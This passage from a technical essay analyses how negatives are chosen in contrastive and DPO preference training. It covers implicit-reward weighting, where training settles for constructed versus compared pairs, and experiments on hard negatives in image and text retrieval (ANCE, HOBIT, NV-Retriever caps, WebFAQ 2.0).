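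$$w_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

The selected candidate becomes the rejected response. With enough candidates, this procedure turns samples from $\mu$ into approximate samples from $p_\theta$, the distribution the gradient requires. $p_\theta$ has the same exponential tilt that Robinson and colleagues apply to embeddings, with the implicit reward in place of similarity.

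The rule has less effect than its form suggests. At the first step every implicit reward is zero, so the rule picks uniformly at random. Later, a small $\beta$ keeps its weighting mild. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and two candidates have the implicit rewards from the earlier example (0.5 and −0.5), the rule selects the first only 2.7 times as often as the second, although training has shifted their odds by a factor of 22,000.

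Chen and colleagues describe the rule as sampling responses in proportion to their log-likelihood under the current model. But the implicit reward measures only the change from the reference model, so a fluent near miss does not score higher for having been likely from the start. Their algorithm's candidate list also includes the chosen response, so a literal implementation will sometimes pair that response with itself, which produces no gradient.

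The rule comes with two proofs. The first shows that the estimated gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is unbiased if the chosen response is a sample from $p_\theta$, and the paper uses this result to argue for generating chosen responses with the current model. But under that condition, the two parts of the likelihood gradient cancel on average, so the model would learn nothing. In the experiments, the current model generates several responses and the best one becomes the chosen response. This selection gives the model something to learn, but the selected response is no longer a sample from $p_\theta$, so the proof does not cover it. The second proof assumes that $\mu$ equals $p_\theta$. By the definition of $p_\theta$, this holds only when every response has the same implicit reward, as at the first step of training.

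### The mutual-information account

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) reaches the same loss from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reveals about another. For any function $T$ of two quantities $u$ and $v$, the Donsker–Varadhan bound holds:

$$I(u;v) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}\big[T(u,v)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{separate}}\big[e^{T(u,v)}\big]$$

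The first average is over pairs that occur together, and the second is over $u$ and $v$ drawn independently. Maximizing the right-hand side over $T$ gives an estimate of the mutual information.

The paper applies this bound to the trained model and an imagined model that writes the chosen responses. It loosens the bound by adding rejected responses to the second average, then estimates that average from one chosen and one rejected response. Apart from a constant, the result is $\log \sigma(T_w - T_l)$, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the values of $T$ for the two responses. If $T$ can be any function, maximizing this expression is the same as training a separate reward model on comparisons. Restricting $T$ to a scaled log ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's gives DPO. Both methods therefore search for the same kind of function, but DPO searches a smaller set.

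The account is less convincing as an explanation of DPO. Mutual information requires a joint distribution, and if two models answer a prompt independently, their answers have no mutual information given the prompt. InfoNCE does not have this problem because its two variables are the anchor and its positive, and its negatives are the positives of other anchors. The equivalent in preference training would be to use good answers to other prompts as the rejected responses.

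The restricted form of $T$ is also a problem. An appendix to *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* assumes that the imagined model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\alpha r}$ and finds that $T$ equals the reward multiplied by $(1-\alpha\beta)/\beta$. In the formula DPO is based on, $\alpha$ is $1/\beta$, so the multiplier is zero and $T$ is the same for every response.

A mutual information estimate based on two candidates can never exceed $\log 2$, or one bit, however much information the two quantities share. The paper acknowledges that the bound is loose with few negatives but argues that a useful gradient matters more for training than an accurate estimate. In a test on correlated Gaussian variables with one negative, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate followed the true trend, but its gradients varied much more than those of an alternative based on the Jensen–Shannon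 divergence. The paper bases its new loss on that alternative.

### How much each pair counts

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The sigmoid is the weight on each pair. It equals the rejected response's softmax probability under InfoNCE with one negative, and it depends only on the margin, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

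| Margin | Pair weight | Multiple of the starting weight | Change in the odds of chosen to rejected since the start, at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.8 | divided by 485 million |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | multiplied by 485 million |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 | multiplied by $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

The large factors in the last column correspond to small changes per word piece, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its word pieces. For two responses of 200 word pieces each, a margin of 2 is reached when the average log-probability per piece rises by only 0.05 in the chosen response and falls by 0.05 in the rejected one.

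When the trained model and the reference model are identical, every pair has the same loss and a weight of 1/2, even if the chosen response has a probability of one in a billion. This limits a claim in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* that DPO cannot update a response whose probability is close to zero. The claim may hold for methods that must first generate the response, but DPO takes its chosen responses from the data.

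A pair's weight cannot exceed 1, so training can at most double it from its initial value of 1/2. InfoNCE has no such limit on a negative's share, because the negatives of one anchor divide a fixed total. In the earlier example at a temperature of 0.1, one hard negative among 1,023 easy ones received 52% of the push. DPO instead sums over separate pairs. In a batch of 128 pairs where one has a margin of −2 and the rest are at 0, the misordered pair has 1.4% of the total weight, compared with 0.8% if its margin were also 0.

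Later in training, a few pairs can still dominate the others as their weights shrink. If the other 127 pairs reach a margin of 5 while one remains at −2, that pair has 51% of the total weight. A pair can remain misordered because it is instructive or because its label is wrong, and the formula gives both the same weight.

A near miss can make the update more specific, because the similarity of the two responses affects the bracket in the gradient. It does not affect the pair weight. If two solutions begin with the same text, the model computes the same probabilities for that text in both, and those terms cancel exactly. For the notebook solution that fails in its last line, training therefore acts only on the text after the two answers diverge. The essay about the usefulness of notebooks shares no opening with the correct solution, so every word of both responses contributes.

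### The optimum when the two responses come from separate sources

The pair weight describes a single training step. Pan and colleagues ask where training ends. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. Their Theorem 4.3 gives the model that minimizes the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

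For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data contain $a$ chosen over $b$ in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ chosen over $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss on this pair is lowest when the model's predicted chance that $a$ wins equals the first product divided by the sum of both. An implicit reward of $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant achieves this for every pair. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is the density ratio that InfoNCE learns when the rejected responses are the negative distribution.

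The exponent $1/\beta$ has a large effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the probability of a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected by 1,024, relative to one that is equally common in both. At $\beta = 1$, with rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the optimum is $\pi_w$.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that rejected responses often matter less. They argue that two rejected distributions can lead to similar models if they differ only where $\pi_w$ is small. This holds only if both stay well above $\pi_w$ there. Suppose a bad response makes up 0.1% of the chosen responses. If it makes up 30% of the rejected responses, its chosen-to-rejected ratio is 1/300 and training suppresses it. If it makes up only 0.1% of them, the ratio is 1 and training doesn't single it out.

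Rejected responses can also come from a distribution that depends on the model being trained. The same density ratio then gives the point where training settles, provided there are many candidates and the rejected distribution is updated as the model changes.

| Source of rejected responses | Where training settles | Effect at $\beta = 0.1$ on a response twice as common in $\pi_w$ as in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
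|---|---|---|
| Reference model | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\beta}$ | 1,024 times as probable |
| Reference model, selected by Chen and colleagues' rule | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/(2\beta)}$ | 32 times as probable |
| Current model | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/(1+\beta)}$ | 1.9 times as probable |

(The last column compares each response with one that is equally common in $\pi_w$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.)

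The sampling rule halves the implicit reward, just as drawing negatives from the model halved the score differences in the earlier two-label example. In the setting of Chen and colleagues' derivation, the rule therefore leads to the same optimum as random selection with twice the $\beta$. Comparing the two at the same $\beta$ cannot show how much of any difference comes from better negatives. An untuned temperature causes the same problem in tests of contrastive losses.

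When rejected responses are sampled from the current model, training comes close to imitating $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues prove a version of this for small $\beta$, where the gradient is approximately that of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. This happens because, while all pair weights are near 1/2, the rejected responses contribute the average gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples, which is always zero. Individual rejected responses still affect the gradient, but their effects cancel on average.

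### Compared and constructed pairs

These results apply to constructed pairs, where a rule determines which response is chosen and which is rejected, for example by choosing text from a strong model and rejecting text from a weaker one. In a compared pair, a judge decides which of two already selected responses is better.

For compared pairs, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write the expected DPO loss, apart from a constant, as

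$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P^*_{ab}\,\|\,P^\theta_{ab}\big)$$

where $n_{ab}$ is the number of times the data compare $a$ with $b$, $P^*_{ab}$ is the true probability that $a$ wins, and $P^\theta_{ab}$ is the probability that the model predicts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a model whose implicit rewards equal the true rewards, up to a constant, makes every term zero. The counts then have no effect on the optimum, because they only multiply zeros.

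A small example shows the difference. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with exponentiated rewards of 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5. The reference model gives each response probability 1/3, and $\beta$ is 1. In the constructed pairs, the chosen responses are A, B and C in the proportions 4:2:1. The sampling proportions in the table apply to the rejected responses in constructed pairs and to both candidates in compared pairs.

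| Sampling proportions of A, B, C | Optimum for constructed pairs | Optimum for compared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 57%, 29%, 14% | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 65%, 33%, 2% | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 76%, 5%, 19% | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 14%, 57%, 29% | 57%, 29%, 14% |

With constructed pairs, often supplying B as a rejected response ranks it below C, although B is better. Often supplying A ranks it last, although it is the best response. In the last row, B would get about 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. The same effect occurs with InfoNCE, where a passage's score falls because a miner often supplies it as a negative. With compared pairs, A can appear in almost every comparison without harm, because it also wins most of them.

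Theorem 4.3 does not apply to compared pairs, because the two responses in a pair are not independent. Suppose the data compare only A with B, and A wins 95% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ and with equal reference probabilities, the optimal odds of A over B are 19 to 1. But A makes up 95% of the chosen responses and 5% of the rejected ones, and B the reverse, so the theorem's formula would give odds of 361 to 1. The formula counts each comparison twice, because every win for A is also a loss for B.

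Many datasets are somewhere in between. Their makers collect several responses to a prompt, rate them all, and reject one with a lower rating. If the ratings are consistent, this cannot reverse the order of A and B. But A now wins every pair against B instead of two in three, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and there is no finite optimum. Something similar happens when developers filter pairs by outcome, for instance by discarding those in which the usually weaker response won. In the ideal case, developers can choose which responses to compare without changing the preferences the model learns, but discarding comparisons based on which response won does change them.

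Even when the choice of comparisons does not change the optimum, it affects how many labels are needed. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the curvature of the expected loss, in which each pair contributes in proportion to the slope of the sigmoid at its margin. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.10 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Comparing two responses of nearly equal reward therefore estimates the difference between them far more precisely than comparing a response with an obviously worse one. In this idealized setting, hard pairs, meaning those with a small quality gap, reduce the number of labels needed without changing the optimum.

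### Which assumptions fail in practice

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, but real preferences may not fit one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Chen, He and colleagues show that the DPO optimum matches each response's average win rate against the sampled candidates, so here the model's preferred response depends on the sampling. If 80% of the candidates are B and 10% each are A and C, the average win rates of A, B and C are 64%, 50% and 36%, so A ranks first. If 80% are C and 10% each are A and B, B ranks first with 64% and A ranks last with 36%. They also prove that when the trained model supplies the candidates for the next round, such preferences make training cycle without converging under some settings.

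A language model also cannot set the reward of every response separately, because all responses share its parameters. Gopalan and colleagues construct an extreme case with three responses and one adjustable number $\theta$. In the notation used here, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so raising B lowers A. If most of the data compare B with C, B usually wins, $\theta$ rises, and A becomes the least likely response. The model's average reward then falls below its starting value. If most of the data compare A with B, $\theta$ falls and the average reward rises. Both results hold with unlimited, correctly labelled comparisons and a starting model that gives each response a probability of one third. The example is artificial, but it shows how the choice of rejected responses can matter even for compared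 pairs, because a model that cannot fit all the comparisons fits the frequent ones best.

Coverage also fails, because the data must link all responses through chains of comparisons, and a real dataset contains only a handful of the possible responses to each prompt. Pan and colleagues prove that a training step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. Their proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log ratio independently. In a neural network, training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others, and the loss does not measure whether those changes are improvements.

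Finally, the invariance result assumes enough labels per pair to determine the true win probabilities, but a typical pair is judged only once, so the observed win rate of the preferred response is 100%. A sufficiently flexible model can then keep lowering the loss by widening every margin. In practice, training stops after one or a few passes through the data, well before any optimum. The trained model therefore depends on the pair weights and on which pairs it saw, so proofs about the optimum cannot establish whether hard pairs help.

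## Experiments that vary the hardness of negatives in embedding training

Proofs about the optimum don't establish how hard the negatives should be in practice. For embeddings, researchers can test this by changing only the negatives while keeping the data, network and loss fixed. Most of these experiments date from 2020 or later, but they test older advice from face recognition.

### Semi-hard negatives in FaceNet

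Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet on 100 to 200 million photographs of about 8 million people. The hardest negative for an anchor photograph is the closest photograph of anyone else. Searching the whole dataset for it would take too much computation, and they expected mislabelled and poor-quality photographs to dominate the negatives found this way. For example, a photograph of the anchor's subject filed under another name would be one of the closest "negatives" in the dataset.

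FaceNet searched for negatives within batches of about 1,800 photographs. Always taking the closest negative could make the network collapse early in training, so that it gave every photograph the same vector. To prevent this, FaceNet used semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is but still inside the margin of the triplet loss.

FaceNet set a record of 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test, but that figure doesn't show how much the rule for choosing negatives contributed. Schroff and colleagues present the rule as something they learned in practice rather than from a controlled comparison.

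### The hardest 5% and the hardest 0.1%

In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) ran a controlled comparison using MoCo v2, an improved version of the queue method from *Momentum Contrast*. They trained it without labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At every step they ranked the negatives in the queue by similarity to the anchor and deleted all but a chosen band. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier on the frozen embeddings.

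| Negatives kept | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hardest 5% | 0.7 |
| Next 5% | 15 |
| The 5% after that | 47 |
| Easiest 95% | about 5 |

The hardest 5% of negatives provided almost all the benefit. Easy negatives still carry some information in bulk, since training on only the second-hardest band lowered performance by 15 points, but adding all the easier negatives reduced the drop to about 5.

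Cai and colleagues also examined the negatives closest to the anchor. With 1,000 classes, about one random negative in a thousand belongs to the anchor's own class, and these tend to be among the closest. The next table gives the classifier's accuracy at two temperatures after they removed different sets of negatives.

| Negatives removed | Accuracy at $\tau = 0.07$ | Accuracy at $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
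| None | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| Hardest 0.1% | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| All of the anchor's class | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| Those in the hardest 0.1% of the anchor's class | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Those in the hardest 0.1% of other classes | 63.7% | 67.4% |

At the lower temperature, removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Removing only the false negatives among them produced the whole gain, whereas removing only the true negatives lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The false negatives therefore caused the harm, while the true negatives in that group helped training.

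The differences were small at the higher temperature, as expected when the loss puts less weight on the nearest items. Raising the temperature also improved accuracy more than any of the filters did at 0.07.

In this experiment, a negative was false if it came from the same ImageNet class as the anchor, because the test was to sort photographs into those classes. Photographs of two dogs of the same breed therefore counted as a match, but for a system that has to recognise individual dogs, they would be a useful hard negative.

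### Harder negatives with and without true positives

Cai and colleagues deleted negatives, while Robinson and colleagues reweighted them smoothly, using the parameter $\beta$ to give more weight to those near the anchor. Robinson and colleagues used SimCLR as their baseline and trained every image model for 400 epochs (passes through the data).

With 510 negatives per anchor, tilting raised accuracy over SimCLR by 7.3 percentage points on STL10 and by 3 on CIFAR-100. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.0%. On CIFAR-10, tilting helped slightly with few negatives and not at all with many. Results on sentences were mixed. In one test of classifying questions by type, accuracy fell from 89.8% without tilting to 89.2% at $\beta = 1$ and 88.7% at $\beta = 2$.

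Tilting also made training faster. On STL10, 60 epochs with $\beta = 1$ matched 400 epochs of SimCLR, and on CIFAR-100, 125 epochs did. Robinson and colleagues suggest that hard negatives keep the gradient from becoming negligible.

Wu and colleagues closed the gap on STL10 by lowering SimCLR's temperature, which also gives hard negatives more weight. The STL10 gain is therefore better evidence for giving hard negatives more weight than for using the tilt to do so.

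As $\beta$ increased and the negatives became harder, accuracy on images first rose and then fell. To find out why, Robinson and colleagues repeated the training but used labels to choose a different image from the anchor's class as the positive, instead of an altered copy of the anchor. They did not use labels for the negatives, so the pool still contained false negatives. Accuracy then rose with $\beta$ and levelled off instead of falling.

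Accuracy fell only when altered copies were the model's only examples of true matches. This suggests that false negatives, which a high $\beta$ favours, caused the decline. If very hard negatives were harmful in themselves, for instance because they made training unstable, accuracy should have fallen in both versions.

True positives can counteract false negatives in two ways. They pull the anchor toward other members of its class, which opposes the push from false negatives, and they improve the correction for false negatives. Robinson and colleagues emphasise the correction, but their experiment changed both at once because it used the same positives for both. The direct pull probably mattered more at high $\beta$, where the correction has little effect even with perfect samples of matches. Using true positives only in the correction would separate the two effects.

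Their other test of false negatives compared hard sampling alone, the correction alone, and both together on STL10. Each alone improved on SimCLR by a similar amount, and the combination did best. Together with Cai and colleagues' deletions, this is fairly strong evidence that the harm depends on unrecognised matches in the case of images, because one group changed the negatives, the other changed the positives, and both reached the same conclusion.

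### Keyword matches and the model's own mistakes

Text search has a much larger pool of negatives, so where they come from matters more. Karpukhin and colleagues combined in-batch negatives with passages that a keyword search ranked highly. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduces ANCE, which takes negatives from the model's current search results, and compares it with this mixture.

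The first column of numbers below measures how high the labelled passage ranks in MS MARCO. It averages one divided by the passage's rank, counting zero if the passage is not in the top ten. The other two columns use NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The model reordered 100 documents found by BM25, the keyword formula, for one of these columns and searched the whole collection for the other.

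| Source of negatives | Rank score, MS MARCO passages | NDCG@10, reordering BM25's documents | NDCG@10, searching all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.261 | 0.615 | 0.543 |
| Hardest in the batch | 0.256 | 0.618 | 0.542 |
| BM25 | 0.299 | 0.626 | 0.529 |
| BM25 and random | 0.311 | 0.629 | 0.557 |
| Current model (ANCE) | 0.330 | 0.641 | 0.615 |

Picking the hardest negatives in a random batch did not help, because such a batch contains almost no hard ones. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between in-batch negatives and the 100 passages the model scored highest for a query.

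BM25 negatives improved passage ranking. Although the model trained on them alone was better than the random-negative baseline at reordering the documents BM25 retrieved, it was worse at searching the full collection. It had learned to tell keyword matches apart but had seen few documents in training that were close to the query for other reasons. Adding random negatives partly corrected this weakness.

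ANCE draws its negatives from the wrong passages that the model itself ranks highest. BM25 negatives had a 15% overlap with the model's top results, while the overlap for ANCE negatives started at 63% and reached 100%. ANCE negatives also produced gradients orders of magnitude larger than those from in-batch negatives.

ANCE had an advantage in this comparison because its training began from a model already trained on BM25 negatives. When Xiong and colleagues started from the same model and trained it on the mixture of BM25 and random negatives, it scored 0.306 on MS MARCO passages, still well below ANCE's 0.330. The document scores are less certain because assessors had not judged 28% of the top-ten documents from the BM25-trained model, against 13% for ANCE, and the usual scoring treats unjudged documents as irrelevant. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the top 20 passages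 contained an answer 81.9% of the time with ANCE and 78.4% with Karpukhin and colleagues' model.

ANCE draws one passage at random from the model's top 200 results, although it is known for using the hardest negatives. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) reports a similar choice. Facebook's engineers trained with only semi-hard negatives, and they needed to search only one randomly chosen part of the index to find them.

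### How often to mine again

Mined negatives go out of date as the model changes, but mining them again takes a lot of computation. Xiong and colleagues needed about ten hours on one GPU to re-encode their document collection. They kept training on the old negatives while other GPUs prepared new ones, and they report that splitting the GPUs evenly between the two tasks kept the delay from doing much harm.

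Yuksel, Rau and Kamps (2025), in *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation*, tested repeated mining in GPL, a method that adapts a search model to a new subject area without human labels. GPL generates artificial queries for documents in that area and mines hard negatives once, before training. Yuksel and colleagues used the model being trained to mine new negatives every 30,000 steps. Average NDCG@10 over 14 datasets rose from 46.4 to 47.7, with gains on 13. On a second benchmark, the average rose from 64.5 to 65.2.

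They also varied the interval on three datasets.

| Steps between searches | Covid-19 research | Finance questions | Scientific claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new search | 71.6 | 32.8 | 66.4 |
| 100,000 | 75.5 | 33.5 | 67.7 |
| 50,000 | 75.1 | 33.8 | 67.3 |
| 30,000 | 76.0 | 33.6 | 67.8 |
| 10,000 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 66.1 |

Repeating the search for negatives gave most of the benefit, and how often it was repeated mattered less. Searching every 10,000 steps was the best of the four refresh intervals on one dataset and the worst on the other two. On one of those two, scientific claims, it scored slightly below GPL. The training loss fits this pattern, since it jumped after the first new search but not after later ones.

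GPL's loss makes frequent mining safer than it would be with InfoNCE. A slower but more accurate teacher model scores the positive and the mined passage, and the search model learns to reproduce the difference between the two scores. If the mined passage also answers the query, the difference is small and the loss doesn't force the two passages apart. This matters because the teacher scored the newly mined passages as more relevant than the original ones, so some were probably false negatives.

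Reorganising the training batches takes less computation. *HOBIT* (Dutta, Nagalapatti and Prabhu, 2026) groups training pairs so that the positives of the other queries in a batch serve as each query's hard negatives. On MS MARCO, it searches about 500,000 training pairs instead of 8.8 million passages. It starts each batch of 128 with eight random pairs, then repeatedly adds the pair that most increases a measure of how hard the batch is for those eight queries.

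The table gives results for a small encoder. The MS MARCO column gives the same rank score as before, multiplied by 100, and the other columns give recall in the top ten results. NGAME and B3 are earlier methods for arranging batches.

| Batches | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.4 | 45.1 | 48.7 |
| B3, arranged once before training | 23.4 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| NGAME, rearranged every epoch | 26.8 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
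| HOBIT, rearranged every epoch | 27.4 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| HOBIT with older embeddings | 27.2 | 51.7 | 52.2 |

Dutta and colleagues attribute B3's poor results to its fixed batches. But B3 also groups examples differently, using another model's embeddings, so the comparison can't show that fixed batches are the cause. With a larger encoder, B3 beat random batches on Natural Questions by 60.4 to 56.1. The last two rows are a better test of staleness because they differ only in the age of the embeddings. HOBIT re-encodes all training pairs before each epoch, while the cached version reuses embeddings saved during the previous epoch. Reusing embeddings lowered the score in each column by less than one point and cut the extra time per epoch on Natural Questions from 35 seconds to 0.2.

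Taken together with Yuksel and colleagues' intervals, this suggests that negatives should follow the model but can lag behind it considerably.

### Negatives that are too close to the positive

HOBIT has a second feature, a penalty on negatives that resemble the positive. Its hardness score for passage $d_j$ as a negative for query $q_i$ with positive $d_i$ is

$$w_{ij} = q_i \cdot d_j - \alpha\, d_i \cdot d_j$$

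where each symbol stands for an embedding of length one. The first term rewards closeness to the query. The second, with a positive weight $\alpha$, penalises closeness to the answer.

The reason lies in the gradient. If one negative has softmax probability $p$ and the rest have almost none, the gradient on the query embedding is close to $(p/\tau)(d_j - d_i)$, and its length is

$$\frac{p}{\tau}\sqrt{2(1 - d_i \cdot d_j)}$$

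The square root is 1 when the negative has similarity 0.5 to the positive. At similarity 0.98 it is 0.2, so the gradient on the query is a fifth as large even though the negative is just as hard. This happens because the pull toward the positive and the push away from its near-duplicate mostly cancel. The near-duplicate is still pushed away from the query at full strength, which does damage if it is a correct answer that was not labelled.

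On Natural Questions, recall increased steadily as Dutta and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 1, their final setting. When they combined HOBIT with ANCE, recall in the top ten rose from 52.7 to 54.5 on TriviaQA but fell from 59.3 to 56.4 on Natural Questions, and the MS MARCO score did not change. Harder batches helped less reliably when the model was already training on mined negatives.

### Caps on the negative's score

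Most current systems use a simpler rule to exclude passages that are too close. Moreira and colleagues proposed it in *NV-Retriever* (2024), and *NV-Embed* (2024) adopted it. A separate embedding model, again called the teacher, scores the positive and all the candidates. The miner discards every candidate whose score exceeds 95% of the positive's and keeps the highest-ranked of the rest.

If a teacher scores the passage about Sala Baker at 0.8, the cap is 0.76. The Frodo passage, at 0.7, stays in as a negative, but an unlabelled passage that names Sauron as the villain and scores 0.78 is excluded. FaceNet's semi-hard selection also ties the limit to the positive's score. But it used the model being trained and was meant mainly to avoid collapse, whereas the newer rule uses a fixed teacher and is meant to exclude false negatives.

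*Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) tuned three versions of the cap. The best settings were a fixed limit of 0.6, a limit 0.15 below the positive's score, and a limit of 90% of the positive's score. For a positive that scores 0.8, these allow negatives with scores up to 0.6, 0.65 and 0.72. A fixed limit works badly when the positive scores low. If the positive scores 0.5, a limit of 0.6 would admit passages that the teacher scores above the positive.

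The 95% cap is still in use. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models that search images of document pages, applies it to page images mined by another model. However, a passage that outscores the positive may be either an unlabelled answer or a negative that the teacher mistakenly scored too high. Because the score alone doesn't show which it is, a cap unavoidably discards both. Cai and colleagues' deletion experiments suggest that these mistakenly scored passages include some of the most useful negatives.

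*Reason to Contrast* (2026) used a reranker, a model that reads the query and candidate together, to select negatives for searches across text, images and video. Training with these negatives gave an overall score of 74.7%, compared with 74.0% when an embedding model selected them. Using the B3 method to arrange batches added less than 0.2 points, probably because batches of 8,192 already contained many hard negatives.

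### When random negatives win

The clearest failure of mined negatives comes from Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026), in *WebFAQ 2.0*. They collected 198 million question-answer pairs from the FAQ pages of websites and mined negatives for 1.25 million questions in 20 languages. BM25 found 200 candidate answers to each question, and a reranker scored them. Starting from the same multilingual model, they then compared four kinds of training:

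- InfoNCE-type training with random negatives
- the same loss with the four candidates that the reranker scored highest
- the same loss with four random candidates, after they discarded those with reranker scores above 0.9 or below 0.1
- a loss that reproduces the reranker's score differences, like the one in GPL, using the top ten candidates

With the InfoNCE-type loss, random negatives gave the best results overall. Using the top four candidates as negatives gave the worst, and filtering them narrowed the gap. Dinzinger and colleagues attribute this to false negatives. The fourth method, which does not treat every mined answer as wrong, beat the other three in most languages other than English but did worse in English.

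Much of the failure comes from using the reranker's top four candidates as negatives. A good reranker gives its highest scores to correct answers, so these candidates are the most likely to be false negatives. FAQ pages make the problem worse because many of their questions, such as "Will it be painful?", make sense only on the page where they appeared, and answers from many other sites would fit them. The dataset also keeps near-duplicate questions from the same site. By contrast, ANCE draws at random from 200 results, so most of its negatives come from further down the list.

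The results of reproducing the reranker's scores fit the false-negative explanation, but this method changes the loss and the number of negatives as well as the treatment of doubtful answers. The filter provides more direct evidence because it didn't change the loss.

### Hard positives and constructed negatives

All the negatives so far came from an existing pool. Writing new ones gives control over the label as well as the difficulty. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) uses written negatives to train embeddings that place people's opinions close to statements they would endorse.

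Ordinary embeddings are poor at telling opposite opinions apart because they respond to wording. In one example, a person writes that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion, yet an untuned model rated the reversed version more similar to the original (0.87) than a statement that made the original point in different words (0.82).

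For each opinion, Blair and colleagues had a language model write two positives and two negatives. The hard positive keeps the opinion but changes the wording, while the hard negative reverses the opinion but keeps most of the wording. In the easy versions, the positive has similar wording and the negative has different wording. They tuned the embedding model on 750 triplets and gave it two tests. The natural test used statements that participants in 11 public consultations had rated, and the model had to place the statement a participant had rated higher closer to that participant's own text. The hard test used new triplets with reversed wording.

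| Positive | Negative | Word overlap with anchor (positive, negative) | Natural test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 0.12, 0.70 | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Easy | Hard | 0.91, 0.70 | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard | Easy | 0.12, 0.12 | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Easy | Easy | 0.91, 0.12 | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No tuning | No tuning | | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Easy triplets lowered accuracy on the natural test, probably because a model can solve them by choosing the text that shares more words with the anchor. When both the positive and the negative are hard, that strategy always gives the wrong answer. Word overlap does not explain everything, because the second row scores higher than the third even though overlap still favours the positive in the second and favours neither text in the third. A hard negative differs from its anchor in only a few words, so a model may also learn from it which words reverse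 an opinion.

Most studies of hard negatives leave the positives unchanged, so it is notable that adding hard positives to hard negatives gained another 1.7 points. In preference training, this corresponds to deciding how to word the chosen response as well as the rejected one.

Blair and colleagues ran two further tests that are relevant to preference data. In the first, they replaced the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the same function of a score difference that DPO uses, with InfoNCE and 16 negatives per anchor. Natural accuracy changed only from 68.7% to 68.6%, so here the construction of the triplets mattered far more than the form of the loss. In the second, they swapped the positive and the negative in some of the training triplets. Swapping 10% hardly changed natural accuracy but lowered hard accuracy from 80.0% to 77.1%. With 30% swapped, natural accuracy was 67.8% and hard accuracy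 was 64.1%. A moderate number of wrong labels therefore mainly reduced accuracy on the difficult cases, and a test on ordinary data would barely have detected the problem.

### What limits useful hardness

These experiments support using negatives of moderate hardness. The lower limit is well established, since easy negatives produce almost no gradient, and both ANCE and the 5% experiment show how much worse a model performs without harder ones. The range also has to change as the model trains, although updating it occasionally gives most of the benefit.

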